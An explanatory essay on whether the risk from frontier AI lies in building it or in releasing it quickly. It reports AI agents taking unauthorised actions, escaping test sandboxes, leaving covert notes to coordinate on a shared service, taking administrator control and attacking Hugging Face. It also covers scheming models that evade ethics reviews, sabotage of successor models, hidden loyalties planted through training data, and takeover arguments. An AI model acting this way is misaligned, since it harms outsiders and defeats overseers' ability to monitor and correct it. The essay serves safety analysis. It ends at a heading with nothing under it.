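# Capability research and deployment pace: does the danger lie in building powerful AI or in releasing it quickly?

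## Building, internal use and release: the stages of an AI model

AI companies do two kinds of work that public debate often treats as one. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, by developing new methods and training stronger models. Deployment makes those models available to other people, as a chatbot, a service that programmers can connect to, or a file to download. Leading developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do both at once. Outsiders mostly notice a new model when it is released, so building it and releasing it look like a single event.

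People who worry about powerful AI disagree about which stage is most dangerous. Some think harm comes with release, when criminals gain a new tool and companies rush to match one another's launches. Others think most of the danger arises earlier, inside the company, once it has a system that can break into computers or help design its own successor.

Whether the danger lies in building powerful AI or in releasing it quickly determines what a company or a law should slow down. If the danger is in release, a developer can train any model as long as it waits before selling it, and a regulator only needs to inspect models that reach the market. But if building is dangerous, inspection at that point comes too late. Some proposals cover both stages. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in November 2026 for regulators who could block internal training as well as commercial releases,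 according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

### From research idea to everyday use

A frontier model, one at or near the highest level of general capability at its time, starts as a research idea, such as a change to the network's design or a new kind of training exercise. No model exists yet, so access means knowing the idea, and only a handful of researchers do. The company can easily drop the idea but cannot take it back from a rival that has learned it, and developers have begun to guard ideas much as they guard finished models. Mathur reports that Anthropic plans to move more of its research into restricted computing clusters to protect its algorithmic secrets.

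Training turns the idea into weights, the long list of numbers that determines how the model behaves. Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous body of data, then use post-training to shape it into an assistant. The engineers who run the process have access to the model and can delay or stop training. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January. Earlier in the year, the company suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning exercises, which train a model by trial, error and reward, after some of its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) took unauthorised actions. The suspension lasted several weeks, and most of that training has since resumed, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

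Testing overlaps with training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report on what was then the company's strongest model, describes snapshots that engineers took during training and a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. At this stage Anthropic also gave the model to external groups, including government organisations, which tested it for cyberattack skills and for signs that people might lose control of it. A developer can retrain or discard a model that tests badly, but the model's actions are harder to undo if they escape the test and reach someone else's computers.

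Internal use begins when staff start using the model in their work. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list the tasks that matter most for safety, including AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the company's core infrastructure. According to Anthropic's risk report, its staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding and data generation while few outsiders had access to it. This stage typically lasts weeks or months, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Some models are never released, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a company may keep a system internal for its whole lifetime.

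A company can switch off an internal model in minutes, but withdrawing the model's work is much harder, because its code is by then in the company's systems and its data may have gone into the next model's training. For this reason, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal deployment as upstream of external deployment, meaning that how a company uses its best system now affects what it can sell later, and when. Internal use also continues after release. Charnock and colleagues deliberately define an internally deployed model by the tasks it does inside the company, whether or not outsiders can use it too.

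In a limited release, the developer chooses its users and binds them by contract. It still runs the model on servers it controls or rents, so it can cut off any user. A general release gives the same kind of access to anyone who signs up. Users send requests and receive answers, but the weights stay under the developer's control, so it can partly reverse even a worldwide release by shutting off access. It cannot take back the answers users have already received. A competitor can collect these in bulk and train its own model on them, a technique known as distillation, and some of the capability then remains available after a shutdown.

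Open-weight release gives everyone the file. Anyone can run it or retrain it, and no one can call the copies back.

The last stage, spread through the economy, takes longest and has no clear end. Businesses build the model into products, and people who never chose to use it start to depend on it or suffer from its mistakes. A developer can still withdraw a hosted model, but doing so becomes more disruptive with every customer. Spread can also lag well behind release. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model to the public in June 2026, it expected more demand than it could reliably serve, and planned to include the model in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks before charging extra for it.

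Companies usually go through these stages in roughly this order, but they don't have to. The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* proposes that companies publicly release models that can nearly automate AI research before using them for that research.

### Two paces and the gap between them

Capability pace is how fast the strongest existing models improve, whether or not they are released. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a way to measure this. It uses "pacing the frontier" to mean controlling when a country, or the world, first builds AIs that exceed some chosen level of capability. One can therefore choose a series of levels and record the date when any model there first passes each one, even if nobody outside the company can use that model.

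Deployment pace is how soon a model is released after training and how fast its use then spreads. A developer can be quick at one and slow at the other, as the rationing of Fable 5 shows.

The internal–public gap is the difference in capability between a developer's best internal model and the best model the public can use. It depends on the pace of both research and release. If capability grows at a steady rate *r* and every model reaches the public after a delay *d*, the gap is *r* × *d*. If research doubles in speed and the delay stays the same, the gap doubles. A widening gap therefore does not prove that a company has become more secretive or more careful.

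Evidence about the size of the gap is thin and comes mostly from people inside the companies. In June 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that the models in its laboratories were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free (The Decoder, *OpenAI CTO dampens expectations of radically improved AI models*). By November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions had described unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic that significantly exceed the public ones (NDTV Profit, *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'*, relaying reporting by Axios). An executive's remark and mostly anonymous accounts can't establish the size of the gap, but they suggest it has grown, which fits the arithmetic above.

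The paces can combine in four ways.

| | Fast release | Slow release |
|---|---|---|
| Fast building | Public models improve quickly and stay close behind internal ones. Everyone sees what is coming, with little time to adjust. | The gap widens. A few companies hold abilities that outsiders have not examined. |
| Slow building | The gap closes. Existing models spread into more and more uses while the frontier barely moves. | Little changes inside or outside the companies. Existing models stay with whoever already has them. |

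Many researchers expect fast building but slow release for models able to do AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep such models internal, a fifth expected public deployment, and the rest thought it would depend on factors such as the company. The sample is small and largely self-selected (182 people received an invitation), so the researchers' reasons are more informative than the percentages.

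One reason is that the same chips can either serve customers or run experiments. Ten interviewees raised this trade-off, which means that when chips are scarce, serving the public slows research. Twelve mentioned the advantage of denying competitors a useful tool. However, ten cited money as a reason to release models. One of them, a startup founder, said that the laboratories need to raise another $20 billion every year and must show investors growing revenue, which an unreleased model does not bring in. If so, fast building depends on fast release to fund it, and a company could build quickly without releasing quickly only for a while.

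### A sealed model, and a world that stops building

Suppose a company trains a model far stronger than any other and locks the only copy of its weights in a vault. Nobody runs it, so no customer can misuse it and no worker loses a job to it. Some danger remains. Somebody might steal the weights, rivals may learn that such a model is possible and try harder to build one, and something may already have gone wrong in training or testing. *Beware delaying public deployment* allows that a sufficiently dangerous model might be unsafe even to train, since it could copy itself out of the company or talk people into deploying it. For a model short of that level, though, locking it away removes nearly all the risk for as long as rivals lack an equivalent, which may not be long. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it expected many other companies to have models of Mythos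 Preview's class within 6 to 12 months.

Locking a model in a vault keeps people safe because nobody uses it at all. Keeping it from the public would not be enough. If the company's employees could use the model, it would still be called unreleased, but it would be writing code, making training data and helping to build its successor. Real companies do use their models internally, since no developer pays for a frontier model in order to lock it away.

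In the opposite case, all capability research stops tonight and every existing model, including those that companies have kept to themselves, is in use everywhere tomorrow. The internal–public gap and the capability pace both fall to zero, yet a great deal of harm could follow at once. Within about two months, roughly 50 partner organisations had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity security flaws, and Anthropic reported that the bottleneck had moved to checking, disclosing and patching them. Attackers with the same model would be looking for the same flaws while the repairs were still waiting. But the attackers' models would no longer improve, so each flaw that defenders repaired in a given program would leave one fewer for a model of that strength to find. Whether defenders would catch up before the worst had happened is uncertain, and the answer probably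 differs between software, which people can patch, and biology, which they mostly cannot.

The order to stop research matters more here than it seems to, because existing models can do some AI research and releasing them everywhere would equip many more people to attempt it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 explains that the company was concerned enough about this to add a safeguard that detects requests to help develop frontier models and diverts them. Without some such barrier, fast release would restart the development of more capable models. Both imaginary worlds break down because AI can be used to make better AI, and this is where the distinction between capability research and deployment is weakest.

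### Cases on the border

When a company publishes a better training method without releasing a model, it raises the pace of capability progress across the field, because any competent rival can now build a stronger system. The pace of deployment stays the same, at least until someone trains and sells a model with the new method. Publishing a method therefore belongs with the building stage, although, like the most open kind of release, it cannot be undone.

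Partner access is harder to classify as either internal use or release. By early June 2026 Anthropic had given, or was about to give, some 200 organisations access to Mythos Preview, and the newer ones alone were based in more than 15 countries. For a security team at one of these organisations the model was deployed, while the public could read its system card but not use it. *Beware delaying public deployment* does not count such an arrangement as public deployment, on the guess that it misses most of the benefits of a public one. Field and colleagues found that when their interviewees said "internal", they generally meant withheld from commercial release, and did not necessarily exclude government agencies. A model described as "internal" or "unreleased" can therefore be in use by anyone from a dozen engineers to several hundred outside institutions.

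Fable 5 shows that a model can be released to different degrees for different users and subjects. Anthropic issued one set of weights in two forms on the same day. The general public got Fable 5, which came with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology and a few other subjects and pass them to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Vetted partners got Mythos 5, with some of those barriers lifted. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no such hand-over, so in those sessions the public had practically the full model. On cybersecurity tasks, however, Fable 5 performed only about as well as Opus 4.8. The gap between internal and public capability had therefore closed in most subjects but not in cybersecurity, which worried Anthropic most.

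Developers can't rely on classifiers to protect an open-weight model as they can with a hosted one. A hosted model's classifiers run on servers the developer controls, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. The developer also loses control over the pace of deployment, because other people make every decision after the release. Some of them will retrain and improve the model, so an open-weight release also contributes to other people's capability research. A mistake is more certain to be permanent at this stage than at any other.

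### Claude Mythos Preview, February to July 2026

Anthropic's documents make it possible to trace one model, Mythos Preview, through these stages with unusual precision. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour alignment review, a check for harmful behaviour by the model itself, before letting staff use it widely. The model passed, and internal use of an early version began on 24 February 2026.

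The public announcement followed six weeks later, on 7 April. Anthropic said that it would not make the model generally available because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It instead gave access through Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software, to 11 named outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) mentions that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so limited release must have started around March. The public therefore went six weeks without being told, but the model stayed inside the company for only part of that time. The six weeks also do not run from the end of training, since staff received an early version in February and development continued.

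On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was extending the programme to about 150 new organisations, and on 9 June it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described this as a public version of the model that only a handful of organisations could use less than three months before. This description is imprecise, because Anthropic's system card presents Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of a new model, with capabilities comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. Measured by capability, the public waited 15 weeks from the first internal use, and is still waiting for the hacking skills. Mythos Preview itself never went on general release, so the delay for that particular model is open-ended. *Beware delaying public deployment* measured the delay this second way and in late June put it at "4 months" so far.

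On 12 June, three days after the general release, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using either new model. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users worldwide, as The Free Press Journal reported. The company announced on 30 June that the government had relaxed the controls, and by 1 July it had restored Fable 5 globally, according to Fortune (2026). It restored Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model from everyone at once, including customers who had built it into their work during those three days.

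Access to the line has since widened but remains selective. On 6 October Anthropic opened a three-tier verification programme through which security professionals can apply for stronger cyber capabilities. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the latest version at $8 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for vetted security teams and life scientists. Partners paid $25 per million for Mythos Preview once their free credits ran out.

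## Harms that can happen before a model is released

Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. People who think that building AI is dangerous in itself worry about periods like this. Their argument has three premises:

1. A capable enough model can cause serious harm from inside the company that built it.
2. Once the model exists, someone can steal it, copy it or press the company into releasing it.
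3. A company that uses the model for AI research lets it shape its successors before outsiders have seen it.

If so, a safety check at release comes too late. The premises don't depend on one another, so even if only the one about theft were true, the check would still miss thefts.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues that a powerful AI model can endanger people who have never used it, even before its developer releases it. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, observed that many companies' safety policies centre on testing before public release. It thinks this approach suits car and toy makers, whose products mainly endanger their users, but it compares powerful AI to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which need strict security long before deployment. METR still wants companies to test before release, since such tests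 can stop customers from using a model for cybercrime or for help with weapons. It also wants them to test before widespread internal use, secure a model's weights before training a stronger one, and tell the public how they manage these risks.

Three months later, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, published a longer analysis, *AI Behind Closed Doors*. In it, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argued that a model used inside its developer can differ from the version sold to customers in several ways. The internal model may lack the safeguards that customers get, because safeguards often reduce a model's abilities and an internal failure does less damage to the company's reputation. It may have much wider permissions, such as reading the company's secret research, changing its code and running programs on its machines. Staff may also give it the most consequential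 work in the company, building the next model.

Stix and colleagues conceded that much of this was speculative because companies disclosed so little. Some of it is no longer speculative, since Anthropic's documents on Mythos Preview describe a version without safeguards and heavy internal use.

### Theft of the model

To steal a model's weights, a thief would have to get into the company's network, perhaps by tricking an employee or breaking into a supplier, then reach the servers that hold the weights and copy them out unnoticed. After that, the thief would need only enough chips to run the model, and a hostile government would have those. The developer's classifiers and account bans would no longer apply. The thief would also avoid most of the cost of developing such a model, which ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) puts in the billions of dollars.

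METR points out that the risk of theft is unusually hard to reverse. A company can stop customers misusing a model by cutting off access, but ending training doesn't remove the risk of theft, because the weights still exist. The company could delete them, but few would destroy something that cost so much to make. Stopping internal use would leave the model's earlier work in place, so METR is too optimistic in thinking it would end the risks of that use.

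The likelihood of theft depends on the company's security. The research organisation RAND grades the protection of weights on a five-level scale. The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level 3. Companies at that level can probably keep out ordinary criminals but not the best state hackers. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said neither fully reached level 3. Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its defences were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and the most advanced state-backed attackers, and that no leading developer had reached the necessary level.

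In April 2026, a small group of outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview, a restricted model, partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) reported that the group guessed the model's location using information other hackers had taken from a training-data company. The group did not take the model file or use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic had already given the model to its partners, so this break-in happened during limited release. But contractors often work on models before release too, so a similar break-in could have happened earlier.

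A company also comes under pressure to release a finished model, because it has paid for the training and investors want revenue. This is a weaker reason not to build the model than the risk of theft, since a company can resist pressure. Anthropic did so when it kept Mythos Preview off general sale.

### Misuse by insiders

An employee with access to a helpful-only version of a model could misuse it without having to steal it. They could ask it to plan a cyberattack or a fraud, and no refusal or misuse filter would stop them. METR adds that society probably does not want a few individuals deciding in secret how to use extremely powerful AI, whatever their motives.

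Insiders can also change the model itself. Stix and colleagues describe an employee who rewrites the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every request, so that the model always acts in the employee's interest. A more patient insider could tamper with the data for the next training run and give the new model a hidden loyalty. If that model then helped train its successor, the successor might inherit the loyalty.

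Companies can't remove this risk simply by restricting access. Limiting a model to a few executives reduces the number of people who could abuse it, but also leaves hardly anyone in a position to notice if they do.

Real cases are scarce, and the nearest that Stix and colleagues offer concerns Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. For a time, its system prompt reportedly included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The case shows how easily someone inside a company can slant a model's answers, though it isn't an example of harm before release, because Grok 3 was already public. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering the instruction in a model used only inside the company.

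### Misaligned behaviour during training and testing

A model can also cause harm that nobody at the company wants. Training rewards whatever the developers measure, which may differ from what they intend. If they count a programming task as done when the tests pass, a model may learn to tamper with the tests. A model may also behave well throughout training but differently in a situation that training did not cover.

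Such faults can matter before a model is released, because developers now train and test models as agents, with tools, computers and long tasks to complete. To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers often switch off its safeguards and have it attack a target. During these tests, nobody knows exactly what the model can do, and only the test environment keeps it from reaching other people's computers.

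Test environments have failed to contain models before release. Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Cybersecurity Tool* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview broke out of a secured environment during pre-release evaluations and reached the internet. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that OpenAI models under test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, concluded that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", and added that a smart misaligned model would already cause harm during training or internal tests, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

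The same fault could do more damage in a model that the company trusts with its own systems. Acharya and Delaney write in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that such a model might run unauthorised copies of itself on company servers, send its own weights outside the company, or corrupt the development of future models.

Stix and colleagues imagine how a model might come to do this. A company gives a model the broad goal of improving AI research. The model cuts training costs to a third, so the company trusts it with more computing power and larger projects. Over time, ethics reviews, legal checks and arguments among staff slow the model down, and it gets better results by quietly avoiding them. Because the company rewards results, further training strengthens the habit. Eventually the model is scheming, meaning it covertly pursues aims its developers do not share while appearing to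 cooperate.

The scenario ends in disaster only if the company keeps extending its trust and its monitoring keeps failing. When Stix and colleagues wrote, researchers had seen only clumsy versions of scheming, in controlled tests. The cases in which models broke out of their test environments show that a model can harm outsiders before release without any hidden plan. They do not prove scheming, since a model can break out simply because doing so helps it finish the task.

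### Concentration of power

The next kind of harm can begin without anyone breaking a rule. If a company's internal model can do the work of thousands of researchers, the company might improve it rapidly through better software alone. Outsiders who watch for new data centres and large chip purchases would see nothing unusual. The company could then enter one industry after another with an AI workforce it can copy at will, and governments might come to depend on the company for intelligence or defence.

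In the worst case that Stix and colleagues consider, a few people use such a model to seize power from an elected government. Coups have traditionally needed many participants, any of whom might refuse or warn someone. A model that could do the planning, hacking and persuasion would remove much of that protection.

This is the most speculative of the harms. It requires a company to pull far ahead of both its rivals and the state, and Stix and colleagues support it with hypothetical scenarios rather than real cases. But unlike misuse by customers, it becomes more likely the longer a company keeps its best model to itself. Once a model is public, rivals have it too, and journalists and researchers can find out what it does. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that companies often fix problems once the public can see them, and that internal use creates no such pressure. METR thinks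 people need to know what unreleased models can do even if they can't use them. For example, someone who knows that AI can make convincing photographs of any scene has reason to distrust a suspicious photograph.

### The research feedback loop

A company can use a model to help build a better one. In the loop that Stix and colleagues describe, AI systems propose experiments, write the code, run the tests and add the successful changes to the company's systems. The resulting model then does the same work, and the cycle repeats, perhaps faster each time. In full recursive self-improvement, AI systems would do all of this themselves.

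Stix and colleagues illustrate the effect of faster research with a small calculation. They assume that better methods currently triple algorithmic efficiency every year, so that after a year developers can get the same performance from a third of the computing power. If AI researchers raise the yearly factor to 9, the company makes a year's worth of the old progress in six months, because 9^½ = 3. Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate of progress, but because growth compounds, it is twice as fast (9 is 3 squared). At three times the old speed, efficiency would grow 27-fold a year, and the company would make a year's worth of the old progress in four months.

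This calculation keeps the speed-up constant, but in a feedback loop it would grow. Work that AI can't speed up would limit that growth. Suppose AI makes 80% of research work ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. The whole process then runs 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times as fast. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the whole process would run only five times as fast, a limit engineers call Amdahl's law.

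Anthropic's models write code so fast that human review has become a bottleneck, according to *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June 2026. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer as well. Some of the human work that slows AI development also keeps it under human control, and a company in a hurry has a reason to hand that work to AI too.

A fast loop is dangerous partly because it leaves little time to examine each model before the next one replaces it. A misaligned model could also pass its faults on to its successors. Charnock and colleagues say it could do this by manipulating safety research, putting exploitable weaknesses into code or poisoning a successor's training data. A model checked at release might then have flaws that came from a predecessor no outsider saw.

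Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) gives three conditions for losing control of an AI system before its release. A company must use the system for AI research, the system must be highly capable, and it must be misaligned and inclined to scheme. Companies already use AI systems for AI research. It is harder to tell whether any system is inclined to scheme, because a scheming system would try to hide it.

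In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. A typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower.

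Models are also doing research, as well as writing code. Anthropic gave a team of its AI agents an open problem in AI safety: how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured how much of the performance gap the agents closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

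Choosing what to try next is harder for the models. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path, showed models the work so far and asked them for a next step. A separate model, which could see how the session turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the human's 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. So the models are often useful when a good researcher is stuck, but they can't yet replace the researcher's judgment.

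OpenAI's figures are similar. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. The company said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system still needed supervision, and people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

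In OpenAI's November report on research acceleration, agents' unaided success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for code that serves models to users, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers changing which tasks they handed over.

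OpenAI also asked its staff where the main ideas in its latest models came from. The pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, they said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher's main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). Researchers working on post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

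The third premise is already true in a modest sense, because unreleased models write much of the code for their successors and have begun to contribute ideas. The figures don't show that people have lost control of the process. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Anthropic thinks it is heading toward AI doing most of the development work while people choose the direction. It warns that if AI systems come to build their successors entirely by themselves, today's rare cases of misalignment could compound from one model to the next until people lose control.

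### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the strongest version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book is about superintelligence, which is AI that surpasses humanity at almost every mental task. They argue that if anyone builds one with methods and knowledge like today's, everyone on Earth will die, even if the builder never means to release it.

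Yudkowsky and Soares begin their argument with how developers make AI. Engineers grow a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they can't read its aims from the result. Training for good performance also may not produce the aims the developers intended. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that satisfy the taste but provide almost no energy.

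A superintelligence with strange aims could harm people without hating them, because most aims are easier to achieve with more energy and materials, and people use both and might interfere. Yudkowsky and Soares think that such a system would escape any laboratory by persuading people, breaking into computers or using technology nobody has thought of, and that humanity would lose the conflict. In their illustrative story, an AI called Sable begins to go wrong during a long problem-solving run inside its company, before it has any customers.

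Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that developers will get only one real attempt. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would be left to learn from this one. Safety methods that work on weaker models would have to work the first time on a model strong enough to defeat everyone, under conditions nobody could test beforehand. They conclude that better security or slower releases would not solve the problem, and they want a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence.

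If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the pace of release hardly matters, except where revenue from released models pays for the next one. But their argument depends on several steps, and the evidence is better for some than for others. Developers admit that they can't fully specify or inspect a model's aims. It is much less certain that imperfect training would produce a system willing to kill everyone, or that people would get only one attempt. The failures of 2026 were serious but survivable warnings, which suggests that developers can learn something from weaker models. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a much stronger model may fail in ways that weaker ones never did. No experiment on current models can settle this, which is a reason to doubt near-certainty in either direction.

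### Is research to blame, or poor security?

Critics can object that each of these harms depends on something besides research. Theft requires weak security, misuse by a dishonest employee requires lax access rules, and harm from a misaligned model requires an insecure test environment or inattentive supervisors. On this view, companies should fix those faults and keep building models. Some critics add that a model harms nobody until someone uses it.

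The objection is a good argument against stopping research altogether. It gives much less support to waiting until release to check a model, because a company has to fix its security, access rules and monitoring before the model exists or before staff start using it. METR's recommendations are mostly fixes of this kind.

Better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks and limiting what employees can see, which Rosen warned could slow the development of new models. In July, OpenAI paused some training to strengthen its research environments after the Hugging Face attack. Oversight can also be weaker than a company believes. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A company can in principle build safely behind good enough defences,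 but stronger models need stronger defences, and competition gives companies a reason to proceed before those defences are ready.

A different objection is that today's models are not capable enough to cause the worst harms. Developers often argue that a model can't cause a catastrophe if it can't carry out the steps, which safety researchers call an inability argument. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, by miclchen, cites METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as an example. METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 40 minutes. This was well below what the model would need to do AI research on its own or to survive as an uncontrolled copy.

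Such arguments go out of date quickly. METR later found that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's test could measure. But benchmark tasks are neater than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that real abilities are far behind the benchmarks and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's November figures support the first claim. If agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, the real research tasks they can finish half the time are probably a few hours long at most, even though models score much higher on tidy software problems.

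This is good evidence that no current model could run the whole research loop alone, but it gives little reassurance about the other harms, which require much less ability. A stolen model only has to be useful to the thief, and an employee who misuses a model can supply the judgment it lacks. A model being tested has to be good enough at hacking to escape the test environment, and some already are. The argument that models aren't capable enough is therefore strongest against concerns about runaway research, AI-assisted coups and extinction, and weakest against concerns about theft and accidents in testing.

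### Harms by the earliest stage at which they can occur

One way to sort these harms is to ask whether each would have happened if the company had never released the model. The table gives the earliest stage at which each could occur. Most could also occur later, and if someone steals the model, harms that would otherwise occur only after release can happen earlier.

| Harm | Earliest stage | Would it have happened had the model never been released? |
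|---|---|---|
| Theft of research methods | Research idea | Yes. The thief can use the methods to train another model. |
| Theft of the weights | Training | Yes, if security is weak enough. |
| Tampering that gives a model a hidden loyalty | Training | Yes. An insider can do this before testing begins. |
| Attacks by a misaligned model on outside computers | Training or testing | Yes. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during testing. |
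| Crime by an employee using a model without safeguards | Testing | Yes. |
| Sabotage of a successor by a misaligned model | Internal use | Yes, if staff let the model write code or training data for the successor. |
| Runaway AI research | Internal use | Yes, if models become able to do nearly all of the work. |
| Concentration of power in one company or group | Internal use | Yes. Withholding the model makes it more likely. |
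| Extinction caused by a superintelligence | Training or testing | Yes, if Yudkowsky and Soares are right. |
| Break-in through a partner's or contractor's account | Usually limited release | Sometimes. Contractors may have access earlier. |
| Large-scale misuse by customers | General release | No, unless someone steals the model and spreads it. |
| Copying of the model's abilities from its answers | Limited or general release | No, unless an insider passes the answers on. |
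| Uncontrolled copies that anyone can modify | Open-weight release | No, unless a thief publishes the weights. |
| Job losses and dependence across the economy | Spread through the economy | Mostly no, though a company could use an internal model to outcompete other firms. |

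## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident as a test of the distinction

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. Hundreds of AI agents running on those models escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. No customer had asked for the attack, and nobody had stolen a model. The incident is the best-documented case so far of models harming outsiders from inside the company that built them. One of the two models went on sale to the public the same week, which allows a rough comparison between its behavior under test and its behavior when customers use it.

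### From a note in May to a break-in in July

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden string of characters called the "flag". Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was supposed to have no contact with the internet or other agents. OpenAI uses such tests to decide which safeguards a release would need, and runs them without the classifiers that normally block hacking.

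The first sign of trouble came in training two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent that could not find a file left a note asking for it in an internal service that many agents shared. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, and by 26 May agents had also reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the internet access in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents using the shared service as a message board. Staff decided that the test could continue. A week later the agents' traffic brought the service down, and engineers discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The engineers rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the messages, and OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July.

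By the next day agents were back on the internet and had started a new message board. On 10 July one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and over the next three days agents gained access to the company's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

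Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. Scientific American reported that Hugging Face did not yet know which model was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, because agents were by then breaking into its internal systems too. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had taken about a week to find out that its own agents were the attackers.

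### What the outside investigators found

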